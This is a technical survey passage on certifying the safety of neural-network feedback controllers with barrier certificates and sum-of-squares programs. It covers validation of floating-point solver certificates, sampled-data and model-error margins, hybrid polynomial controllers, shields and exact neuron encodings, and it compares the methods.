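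The extra conditions contain only B and their own multipliers. For seven states, a box described by seven quadratic inequalities and B of degree 4, each one needs a Gram matrix of side 36, compared with 120 for a Lie condition with a cubic surrogate. The added conservatism can matter more than the added computation, because the whole set where B ≥ 0 must now fit strictly inside D. If it cannot, it is enough to require the weaker condition that hₗ increases along trajectories, for every error in [−μ, μ], at every edge state where hₗ = 0 and B ≥ 0. The state then moves back into D wherever it touches the edge.

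Yang and colleagues' published certificates do not satisfy the first version of the repair. In their three-state example, D is a ball of radius 4, and B is about 1,388 at the edge state (0, 0, −4). This does not show that any trajectory leaves D at that state.

### Why the Lie condition must be strict

Let dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = −x³, with initial state −1 and unsafe state 1. Then B is 1 at the initial state and −1 at the unsafe state. The Lie derivative LB = −3x² is 0 at x = 0, the only zero of B, so the condition LB ≥ 0 holds on the zero level set. The state nevertheless moves from −1 to 1 in two seconds. The condition does not prevent this because LB is zero only at the instant the state crosses x = 0, and B decreases both before and after.

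Requiring LB > 0 excludes this case, as does requiring LB ≥ λB over the whole domain. Wu and colleagues use the second condition with a constant λ and the opposite sign of B. Under this condition, b(t) = B(x(t)) satisfies b′ ≥ λb along a trajectory. For constant λ, b(t)e^(−λt) therefore never decreases, so b cannot become negative if it starts non-negative. For B = −x³, the condition would require λx ≥ 3 at every x ≠ 0, which is impossible near zero. The argument also works when λ is a polynomial, because λ is bounded on D.

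The sum-of-squares constraint imposes its inequality on all of D, so it would remain sound with δ₂ = 0. The danger is in checking LB ≥ 0 directly on the level set, by hand or with an SMT solver. In the sum-of-squares proof, δ₂ instead absorbs numerical error.

### Certificates from a floating-point solver

*Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) states that semidefinite feasibility problems can in theory be solved in polynomial time "to any fixed accuracy". A solver starts from a positive semidefinite matrix Q that violates the equations, reduces the violation step by step, and stops when it is small. The resulting polynomial zᵀQz is therefore close to the target polynomial but not equal to it.

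The result can be badly wrong. Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, considers a program loop that replaces x₁ by x₁x₂ and then x₂ by −x₁, starting anywhere in a disc of radius 1.5. An optimiser returned the polynomial

1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5·10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴),

which is supposed to stay non-negative for ever. From the state (1.06, 1.06), it is about −2.4 after the third pass. Roux also shows that a polynomial of degree 6, published in 2015 as an invariant of another loop, is not one.

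Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, attribute unreliable solver answers to floating-point errors, poorly conditioned problems, failure of strict feasibility and details of the solver's algorithm. Sum-of-squares problems are especially prone to poor conditioning, and *The Lorenz system as a gradient-like system* (2024) suggests that computing high powers in finite precision is the likely cause. Higher-precision solvers reduce the error, but *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) notes that their certificates still satisfy the equations only approximately.

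A separate check can turn the approximate answer into a proof. It first takes the solver's coefficients for B, λ and the multipliers as exact numbers, which leaves a fixed polynomial q in each of the three conditions. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in the paper behind those slides, then prove that q is SOS as follows, where Q is the returned s × s Gram matrix.

1. Check that every monomial of q is a product of two entries of z.
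2. Compute δ, the largest difference between a coefficient of q and the matching coefficient of zᵀQz, in rational or interval arithmetic.
3. Check that Q − sδI is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix.

The third step works because some matrix E with entries no larger than δ corrects the mismatch exactly, so that q = zᵀ(Q + E)z. Adding E lowers the smallest eigenvalue of Q by at most sδ, so Q + E is positive semidefinite too. To test the matrix, the method runs a Cholesky decomposition, which looks for an R with RᵀR equal to the matrix and fails if the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Lowering the diagonal by a further constant c covers the decomposition's rounding errors. Martin-Dorel and Roux report that δ is typically around 10⁻⁸, so sδ is around 10⁻⁵ for a matrix of side 1,000, while c is at most 10⁻¹⁰. The check takes far less time than the solver, and they proved it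 correct in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, so the solver does not need to be trusted.

The check fails if Q has an eigenvalue too close to zero. The hand-made certificate for the gain of 3 ended in (x − ε)² + 0.0299. With the monomials x and ε, the square has the Gram matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and one of its eigenvalues is exactly zero. Subtracting any multiple of the identity makes it negative. Raising the multiplier ν from 1 to 1.1 changes the expression to

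x² − 2xε + 1.1ε² + 0.0218,

whose full Gram matrix has smallest eigenvalue 0.0218. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the check needs only 3·10⁻⁸. A solver can look for such a matrix from the start if it has to keep Q − sδI, and not just Q, positive semidefinite. Roux and colleagues call their procedure padding. It tests whether an exact solution exists near the solver's output, and they report some successful preliminary experiments.

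Maximising a quantity such as the certified radius reduces the margin, because an optimum lies on the boundary of the feasible set. The second certificate in Yang and colleagues' oscillator example has coefficients as large as 22.7, but it falls to about 0.02 on the edge of the largest certified disc and rises to about −0.02 on the unsafe disc. Fixing the squared radius at the required 1.21, slightly below the 1.2201 they obtained, and solving again to maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrices would restore some margin. Yang and colleagues present PENBMI's numerical solution as the certificate and describe no check of the Gram matrices. The tolerance radius of Zeng and colleagues comes from the same solver and needs the same check. Tools that check B with an SMT solver, such as FOSSIL, avoid the problem because they do not rely on a Gram matrix.

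The constant δ₂ is a simpler repair on a bounded domain. If all states and errors lie in [−1, 1] after rescaling, no monomial exceeds 1 in absolute value, so a mismatch of δ per coefficient changes q by at most δ times the number of monomials. For a seven-state problem with 1,716 monomials and δ = 10⁻⁸, this is about 2·10⁻⁵. An eigenvalue of −η in Q can lower q by at most another sη. If δ₂ exceeds the sum of these two bounds and the multipliers are non-negative, the Lie derivative stays positive on the zero level set, even when Q is singular. Rescaling is essential because, with states up to 10, a monomial of degree 6 can reach a million, and the same mismatch in a single coefficient could then change q by 0.01.

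The other option is exact arithmetic. The program described in *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* (2026), a work on a different use of sums of squares, runs within seconds and uses only rational numbers. It expands the target polynomial, compares it with zᵀQz monomial by monomial and tests Q by elimination. It first needs a rational Q that satisfies the equations exactly. Rounding the solver's output usually gives one, but Martin-Dorel and Roux point out that the rounding is heuristic and that denominators can become very large in the later computations. Exact methods can prove inequalities that have no margin, where solvers struggle. Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, shows that one common reduction to semidefinite programming generally produces such problems. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2025),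 in *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs*, combine a numerical solution with exact algebra and certify many instances that a purely symbolic method could not solve. A barrier proof can usually do without exact methods, because each of its conditions leaves room for a margin.

### A controller that updates every T seconds

The theorem assumes that the input follows the state continuously. A digital controller reads the state, computes an output and holds it for T seconds. If the network is −3 tanh(x), T = 1 and the state starts at 0.5, the controller applies an input of −1.39 for one second, and the state passes zero and reaches −0.9 after 0.95 seconds. The same network is safe under continuous control.

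A larger error bound accounts for the delay. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the network on D and v an upper limit on the speed of the state. Between updates the state moves by at most vT, so the held output differs from k(x(t)) by at most LvT, and from p(x(t)) by at most μ + LvT. If L = 5, v = 2 and T = 0.01, the state moves by at most 0.02 and the correction is 0.1, so the certificate must hold for every error up to μ + 0.1. The input jumps at each update, but the jumps do not affect the proof of the theorem, which uses only the moments just after the last state with B = 0, when the input is constant. For the same reason, the tiny steps that rounding adds to the computed output do not matter.

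In the running example, L = 3 and the speed is at most 1 + 2.285 ≈ 3.3. The condition for B = r² − x² becomes 2r − r³ > 0.285 + 9.9T. The left side is at most 1.089, so the proof holds for update periods T up to 0.08 seconds. Bounding the speed and slope only near the barrier would allow longer periods.

Other imperfections between sensor and motor have the same form. The table uses L = 5 and v = 2 again.

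| Deviation | Added to μ | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output held for T | LvT | 0.01 s | 0.1 |
| Computation takes time τ | Lvτ | 0.004 s | 0.04 |
| Measured state off by up to e | Le | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Motor follows its command with time constant θ | Lvθ | 0.01 s | 0.1 |

The last row assumes that the motor starts within Lvθ of its command. The four amounts total 0.265, which would use most of many controllers' tolerance. A steep network is therefore harder to certify on real hardware even when its polynomial fits well.

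Some methods include the update period in the proof. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) imposes a condition with a margin only at the update times, and proves that the system stays safe at all times if each held input satisfies it. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) adds a clock to the differential equation and lets the physical system evolve for at most one period between control decisions. Discrete-time barrier certificates, as in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), constrain B only from one step to the next, so by themselves they don't rule out the system becoming unsafe and returning to a safe state between steps.

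In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) write that most tools for verifying neural controllers assume a fixed control period and need more computation as that period shrinks. They replace the network with a piecewise linear model plus noise, much like a surrogate with an error variable on each cell, and apply the method to a vision-based system that taxis an aircraft. They call it the first verification method for continuously acting neural controllers, but that seems too broad, since Yang and colleagues had already treated such controllers with barrier certificates in 2021.

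### Errors in the model of the physical system

The differential equation never describes the machine exactly. If the true system is dx/dt = f(x, u) + d, where each component dᵢ stays within ±Dᵢ, the components of d become further error variables. For an input that enters linearly, the condition at every state with B = 0 is

a(x) > μ|b(x)| + Σ Dᵢ |∂B/∂xᵢ|.

In the running example, the barrier at |x| = 0.816 tolerates any disturbance below 0.80.

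Modeling the error more specifically lets the proof cover a wider range of systems. Suppose the uncontrolled system grows at an unknown rate a instead of 1, so that dx/dt = ax + u. If we treat the discrepancy (a − 1)x as a disturbance, it is at most a − 1 on the domain, and the proof covers rates up to 1.80. If we instead treat a itself as the uncertain quantity, the condition becomes (3 − a)r − r³ > 0.285, and a barrier at r = 0.52 covers rates up to 2.18. The network actually keeps the system safe for rates up to 2.77.

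An engineer can compute μ from the network's weights, but the limits Dᵢ have to come from measurements, and no calculation can confirm them. Recorded data show how far the model was off under the conditions of the recording, and a worn tyre or a heavier load can make the error larger. Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs*, writes that a proof for an aircraft's flight software would have to start from the program, a model of the plane and hypotheses about its environment. He adds that such proofs are not yet possible in practice, because real flight software interpolates between many controllers for different speeds, altitudes and loads, and also includes discrete behaviour.

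## When is it better to change the network or to keep it exact?

The surrogate method leaves the trained network unchanged and uses part of the safety margin to cover the gap between k and p. If the margin is too small, an engineer can either replace the network with a controller that a sum-of-squares program handles more easily, or keep the network and describe every neuron in the program, with no polynomial approximation.

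### A polynomial plus a small network

A hybrid design from 2023 replaces a deep network with a controller of the form

u(x) = p(x) + tanh(h(x)),

where p is a quadratic polynomial and tanh(h(x)) is a small network with one hidden layer. The hidden neurons square their inputs, so h is a quadratic polynomial too.

Training takes four stages. Reinforcement learning first produces a large network, using a reward that is high near a goal set and low near the unsafe set. Least squares on sampled states then fits p to this network. Next, the small network learns the difference between the large network and p. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the small network further while p stays fixed. This stage rewards the closed loop for avoiding the unsafe set and reaching the goal, whether or not the controller still agrees with the large network.

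One extra variable then makes the closed loop polynomial. Let y = tanh(h(x)). The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so

dx/dt = f(x, p(x) + y), dy/dt = (1 − y²) ∇h(x) · f(x, p(x) + y).

If f is a polynomial, both equations are polynomial and exact. Prajna's change of variables needs about one new variable per neuron in an ordinary tanh network, but here one new variable is enough for any number of hidden neurons.

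The relation y = tanh(h(x)), which is used to describe the sets in the proof, is still not polynomial. A Taylor model of tanh(h(x)) on a box around X₀ gives a polynomial q and a number δ with |y − q(x)| ≤ δ, and the same computation gives bounds for Xᵤ and D. Replacing the exact relation with these bounds enlarges the sets, so they contain every true pair (x, y) and some spurious ones. Every trajectory of the real system is also a trajectory of the enlarged system, so a certificate B(x, y) for the enlarged system proves the real one safe.

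The published sum-of-squares program still has an error variable ε in the Lie condition. ε is useful if f itself needs a polynomial approximation. If f is a polynomial, the exact equations make ε unnecessary, and keeping it only makes the condition stricter.

The surrogate method is a special case of the change of variables. If B does not depend on y, the equation for dy/dt drops out, and the proof uses only the fact that y lies within δ of q(x). This is the surrogate method with the polynomial p + q and the error bound δ. The change of variables can therefore improve on the surrogate method only if B depends on y.

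A poor Taylor model can still defeat the proof. Take dx/dt = x − 1.2 tanh(x) again, with X₀ = [−0.5, 0.5] and the unsafe set 0.9 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. With y = tanh(x), the system becomes

dx/dt = x − 1.2y, dy/dt = (1 − y²)(x − 1.2y),

so every pair with x = 1.2y is an equilibrium. Suppose the sets use the Taylor cubic, |y − x + x³/3| ≤ 0.096. They then contain the whole line of equilibria from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.75). B must be non-negative at the first point and negative at the second, so it is zero somewhere between them, where its Lie derivative is zero. No certificate of any degree exists. With the near-minimax cubic, the earlier certificate B = 0.36 − x² still works.

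The hybrid design also gives the solver a larger problem than a quadratic surrogate does. For seven states, physics of degree 3 and a quadratic B, the Gram matrix has side 45 for a quadratic surrogate with one error variable and 495 for the hybrid. A polynomial controller of degree 8 would need side 792. The hybrid's approximation task is much easier, though, because tanh of a quadratic has no kinks and no layers through which errors can propagate.

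In an example with three states, the large network had five hidden layers of 128 neurons, about 67,000 parameters in total, and smaller networks failed to control the system. The hybrid controller that replaced it had 30 hidden neurons. These neurons square their inputs, so they can only produce a quadratic polynomial, which has 10 coefficients in three variables. The whole controller therefore has 20 coefficients, and most of the 30 neurons add nothing, except perhaps easier training. At the origin, which is the goal, the published h equals 9.051 and tanh(h) is within 10⁻⁷ of 1, so the network adds a nearly constant 1 to the control input there.

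### What the comparison proves, and about which controller

The hybrid design was tested on ten systems with up to seven states, alongside two simpler ways to replace the large network. Each proof had to establish both safety and convergence to the goal set. For convergence, the solver, PENBMI, searched for a function V that is at most zero only inside the goal set and satisfies LV ≤ −rV on the domain for some r > 0. Along a trajectory, V is then at most V(0)e^(−rt), so the trajectory approaches the goal as long as it stays in the domain. A test counted as a success only if PENBMI found both V and the function proving safety, each with degree at most 6, within three hours.

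| Replacement for the large network | What the proof covers | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic polynomial plus small network | The hybrid controller | 10 of 10 |
| Polynomial of degree up to 8, fitted to the large network | The polynomial used as the controller | 5 of 10 |
| Ordinary network with one hidden layer of 20 to 50 neurons, trained to imitate the large one | The small network, through a polynomial approximation | 4 of 10 |

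None of these proofs covers the large network. In the second row, the polynomial itself controls the system and no error bound connects it to the network, so this row doesn't test the surrogate method. Only the third row resembles the surrogate method, but its proof is for a different network, chosen because its smaller Lipschitz constant allows a tighter error bound.

The table does not include a test of the surrogate method on the large network with a rigorous μ. It therefore shows that the hybrid is the easiest of the three replacements to verify, but not that the network had to be replaced. The other two rows are also hard to interpret for safety alone because the proofs had to establish convergence too, and a proof may fail because of V even if a barrier certificate exists.

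Verifying the polynomial controllers took 4.3 to 9.5 times as long as verifying the hybrids on the five systems where both succeeded. The third approach was also slower than the hybrid, averaging 8.18 seconds over its four successes. These times exclude training, and the hybrid needs two rounds of reinforcement learning and one round of imitation. The comparison does not measure how well the three controllers perform, so a designer would still have to check whether the hybrid brings the system to its goal as quickly as the large network did.

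### A verified program that guards the network

Engineers can keep a network they cannot verify if a simpler, verified controller takes over when needed. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds such a controller as a short deterministic program that imitates the network. A solver searches for an inductive invariant, a set of safe states that the system cannot leave while the program is in control. At runtime, a shield predicts the state that the network's next action would lead to and applies the program's action instead if that state lies outside the invariant.

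The proof covers the network and the shield together. It makes no assumption about what the network computes, so it needs no error bound, and an engineer can retrain the network without repeating the proof. But the approach depends on predicting the next state accurately, so errors in the physical model matter as they do for a barrier certificate.

A shield can keep a system safe without bringing it to rest at zero, as the network controller u = −1.2 tanh(x) for dx/dt = x + u shows. From x = 0.85, the network alone lets the state drift into the unsafe set. The linear controller u = −1.2x keeps the state inside |x| ≤ 0.877, as the earlier certificate B = 0.77 − x² shows. With a shield, the network moves the state outwards at about 0.03 per second until the next step would cross 0.877, and the linear controller then moves it back at about 0.18 per second. With short time steps, the linear controller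 acts in about one step in seven, and the state stays near 0.877 indefinitely. The linear controller alone would bring the state to zero.

This happens because the network and the program disagree near the edge of the invariant. Making the program imitate the network should keep such interventions rare, and *An Inductive Synthesis Framework* gives this as a reason to expect the combined system to perform close to optimally. A small invariant can still reduce performance, because the shield also overrides safe actions that lead outside the invariant. In one of the paper's examples, the invariant is much smaller than the set of permissible states.

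Training the simple program directly, without first training a large network, failed in two sets of tests. On an inverted pendulum, reinforcement learning and random search both produced linear programs that overfitted. In tests of the hybrid design, reinforcement learning could not train a polynomial controller with square activations that worked in simulation, at sizes up to five layers and 250 neurons. The large network is thus useful as a teacher even if it never controls the real system.

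### Networks whose neurons are polynomial or algebraic

A network with square activations is a polynomial, so the Lie condition needs no error variable. But the degree doubles with each hidden layer, so a network with three hidden layers has degree 8 and can be as hard for the solver as a degree-8 surrogate.

Algebraic activations avoid the growth in degree by using one new variable per neuron. For example, the function z = a/√(1 + a²) looks much like tanh, and its values are exactly the solutions of

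z²(1 + a²) = a², za ≥ 0.

A sum-of-squares program can use both relations directly. It can also use a quotient of two polynomials, z = P(a)/Q(a) with Q positive, because this satisfies zQ(a) = P(a). *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023) treats the closed loop as a dynamical system with equality and inequality constraints that come from the network, and proves stability by sum-of-squares optimisation.

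A Bernstein activation is a polynomial on an interval, with coefficients c₀, …, cₙ trained separately for each neuron. Its output on the interval always lies between the smallest and largest coefficients. For example, the coefficients 0, 1, 0 on [0, 1] represent 2z(1 − z). They give an upper bound of 1, twice the true maximum of 0.5. Cutting the interval in half gives the coefficients 0, 0.5, 0.5 on the left half, and the bound becomes exact. Tight bounds take little computation because the new coefficients require only a few additions and multiplications.

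*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses these bounds to compute a network's backward reachable set, the set of inputs that the network maps into a given target set. If the network represents a closed loop over several steps and the target is the unsafe set, every state outside the backward reachable set is safe for those steps.

1. It computes linear bounds on the network's output by bound propagation, with two parallel lines around each activation.
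2. It works backwards from the target and discards inputs that cannot reach it.
3. It splits the undecided regions, either along an input or along the values of several neurons, wherever it expects the largest reduction of the gap between the bounds.

At every stage, the algorithm keeps an inner collection of regions, whose inputs are guaranteed to reach the target, and an outer collection, which contains every input that reaches it. When BernBRS splits p neurons at once, it nests the range restrictions and creates at most 2p + 1 regions, whereas combining three ranges for each neuron would create 3ᵖ.

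Albool and Shoukry apply the method to a network that approximates the closed loop of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, after linearisation. Their guarantees cover this network, which they compare with the original simulator only by experiment. A proof for the robot itself would need a bound on the difference between the network and the simulator, which μ provides in the surrogate method. The same limit applies to their second large example, a Bernstein network that imitates part of the language model TinyBERT.

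Bernstein activations could also help in a barrier proof, though nobody appears to have tried this. They are polynomials, so the Taylor model computation needs no separate enclosure for them, and only the terms above the chosen degree enter the remainder.

### Every neuron in the proof

To keep a ReLU network exact, one can give each neuron its own variable. The output z = max(0, a) of a neuron with input a is the only number that satisfies

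z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z(z − a) = 0.

The equation makes z either 0 or a, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Each neuron's input is a linear function of earlier variables, so these relations describe a network of any depth exactly. The mixed-integer encoding of ReLU is also exact, but it uses a binary variable instead of a quadratic equation.

The Lie condition then has one variable zᵢ for each neuron in place of ε. As before, only the multipliers of the inequalities have to be SOS. Consider the system dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −3x + z, where z = max(0, x). For B = r² − x², the Lie derivative is 4x² − 2xz. With λ = −2 and the multiplier −2 for the equation z(z − x) = 0, the expression in the constraint becomes

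4x² − 2xz + 2(r² − x²) + 2z(z − x) − δ₂ = 2(x − z)² + 2r² − δ₂,

which is a sum of squares if δ₂ is at most 2r². The proof has no loss from the kink at x = 0, where a cubic approximation of the neuron has an error of at least 0.063 on [−1, 1].

*Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) uses constraints of this kind to prove stability, meaning that trajectories near an equilibrium stay near it and converge to it. It does this by searching for a Lyapunov function, which is positive away from the equilibrium and decreases along trajectories. An algorithm then enlarges the tested region step by step to estimate the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges. Trajectories cannot leave a set of the form V ≤ c on which V decreases, so the result also proves safety if this set contains X₀ and avoids Xᵤ.

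The function tanh has no exact description by polynomial equations and inequalities, so the program encloses it. A common enclosure is a sector, the region between two lines through the origin. For inputs with |a| ≤ A, tanh satisfies

(z − αa)(a − z) ≥ 0, with α = tanh(A)/A,

which places z between αa and a. At a = 0.5 with A = 1, the interval is from 0.381 to 0.5, about 15 times as wide as that of a Taylor cubic on [−0.5, 0.5]. But the sector shrinks to a point at a = 0, unlike a constant error bound μ. That makes sectors suitable for proofs of stability, which a constant μ cannot support, because a disturbance of fixed size can always push the state away from the equilibrium.

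For the controller −1.2 tanh(x), any barrier needs tanh(|x|) to be greater than 0.833|x|. A sector on [−1, 1] has α = 0.762, which is too small. Shrinking the domain to [−0.6, 0.6], which also made the proof work with the Taylor cubic, raises α to 0.895, and the proof then succeeds with any barrier between 0.5 and 0.6.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) uses the exact ReLU description for discrete-time systems, and sectors or similar enclosures for other activations. It also describes the network's output at the next state, which presumably adds a second variable for each neuron.

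The number of variables is the main obstacle. The table shows the size of one Lie constraint for a system with two states, assuming the solver uses all monomials up to the required degree. Each entry gives the side length of the Gram matrix, followed by the number of equations.

| Degree of the Lie constraint | Surrogate with one error variable | 20 neurons | 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4; 10 | 23; 276 | 131; 8,646 |
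| 4 | 10; 35 | 276; 14,950 | 8,646; about 13 million |
| 6 | 20; 84 | 2,300; 376,740 | 383,306; about 8 billion |

The degree is 2 when the physics is linear and B is quadratic. The exact method can then handle more than a hundred neurons and has a clear advantage for a ReLU controller with strong kinks. With nonlinear physics, the degree is usually at least 4, and a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons is too large for the exact method unless the solver exploits the fact that each neuron depends only on the layer before it. The surrogate column does not depend on network size, because the network appears only in the separate computation of μ.

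### Neural barriers without sums of squares

Other methods drop the semidefinite program and enclose every part of the Lie condition directly. Vertovec and colleagues combine their linear bounds on a barrier network's gradient with first-order Taylor enclosures of the physics. Multiplying the two gives a linear lower bound on the Lie derivative over a small region. The regions are simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three), and as with boxes, checking the corners is enough. If this gives neither a proof nor a counterexample, the method halves the simplex by bisecting its longest edge.

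On tanh networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for two systems, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. For a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, it took 145 seconds and dReal timed out. The slowest system needed three million regions and 36 minutes, although its network had only two layers of 64 neurons, so the number of regions can matter more than the size of the network. The hardware was an ordinary desktop with a 6 GB graphics card.

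The experiments verify control barrier functions, which require that at every state some admissible input keeps the system safe. A neural controller chooses one particular input, which may not be that one. To verify a given controller k, one would replace the choice of input with linear bounds on k, and such bounds already exist.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, compute enclosures while training the barrier. Each training step passes sets through the barrier network as zonotopes. It encloses the values of B on X₀ and Xᵤ, covers the zero level set of B with small zonotopes, and encloses the Lie derivative on each of them. The loss measures how far these enclosures violate the three barrier conditions. When the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold for every state, so no separate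 verification is needed.

This method succeeded from all ten random starting points on 13 systems with two to nine states. It solved the four non-polynomial systems, which have three to nine states, in about a second or less. Three linear systems allow a direct comparison with PRoTECT, a sum-of-squares tool.

| States | Set-based training | PRoTECT | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 9.9 s |
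| 6 | 3.1 s | 7.7 s | 12.2 s (70% of runs succeeded) |
| 8 | 1.0 s | 67.8 s | 47.7 s (80% of runs succeeded) |

PRoTECT's running time grew about ninefold with every two extra states. On a polynomial system with two states, however, it was faster than set-based training, taking 0.3 seconds compared with 1.4 seconds.

The perfect success rate depends on settings chosen for each system. In a separate test, Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the barrier network and the way the method splits the zero level set. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100% for a polynomial system with three states and never exceeded 90% for a system with an exponential term. The networks in this test had ten neurons or fewer, and none of the 13 systems has a separate neural controller. Adding one would widen the enclosure of the Lie derivative, and the experiments do not show how wide it can get before training fails.

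### Comparing the network with a trusted linear loop

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) bounds how far a neural closed loop can stray from a linear one with a conventional controller when both start from the same state. The difference between the network's outputs at the two loops' current states equals the network's gradient at some point between those states, multiplied by the difference in state. The analysis can therefore replace the network with a matrix that varies within known limits. It also splits the network's training error into a linear part and a remainder that is at most proportional to the reference state and input.

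Integral quadratic constraints then describe this remainder and other uncertainties, such as time delays and unmodelled dynamics. Such a constraint bounds a component by an inequality on the integral of a quadratic expression in its input and output. The sector inequality, integrated over time, is an example. A matrix inequality finally gives a bound on the peak deviation, of the form

peak deviation < σ √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²),

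where d is the input signal, x̂ is the state of the reference loop, and each norm is the square root of the signal's integrated square. If σ = 0.1 and the square root is 2, the output stays within 0.2 of the reference. The system is safe if the reference output keeps a larger distance than that from the unsafe set.

Unlike a barrier certificate for dx/dt = f(x, k(x)), this approach covers delays, but it needs a linear reference loop and a differentiable network. With several control outputs, each row of the matrix needs its own intermediate point, because the mean value argument holds for only one output at a time. For example, the curve (cos t, sin t) returns to its starting point after a full turn, although its derivative is never zero. The constant of proportionality for the remainder must hold at every state and input that can occur, so it must be computed rigorously, just as μ must be.

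### Matching the method to the system

| Method | States | Network size | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with error bound | Up to 12 in published tests | Affects only the error check | Best if smooth, or with weak kinks |
| Hybrid controller | Up to 7 | Replaces the original network | Square and one tanh |
| Verified program with shield | Limited by the program's own proof | Any | Any |
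| Exact neurons in the SOS program | Few if the physics is nonlinear | Tens of neurons, or over a hundred if the constraint is quadratic | ReLU exactly, tanh through sectors |
| Linear bounds on a neural barrier | Few, because of splitting | Barrier layers of up to 256 neurons | Any with one-sided derivatives |
| Set-based training of a barrier | Up to 9 | Barriers with about ten neurons | Any with a sound enclosure |

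The surrogate method is the best starting point for certifying an existing smooth network on a polynomial system, because the solver's problem stays small however large the network is. The exact method works best for a ReLU controller that has few neurons and switches abruptly. If retraining is allowed, the hybrid controller is a strong option for systems with up to seven states. Of these methods, only the shield works for a network of any size, provided that the machine can run the verified program and the prediction alongside the network. Neural barriers are the natural choice if the physics is far from polynomial. For one of the two-state systems on which Vertovec and colleagues test their method, semidefinite programming reportedly cannot find a barrier certificate of degree below 6.

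These recommendations are based on arithmetic and separate experiments. No published test appears to run the surrogate method and the exact encoding on the same neural controller, or to compare either with a hybrid controller on the original network's task. The results for exact encodings concern stability, while those for surrogates concern safety, so their success rates are not comparable. The most informative missing experiment would take one trained ReLU controller for a system with two or three states, vary the number of neurons, and record the neuron counts at which the exact program becomes too large and the surrogate's error bound becomes too loose.
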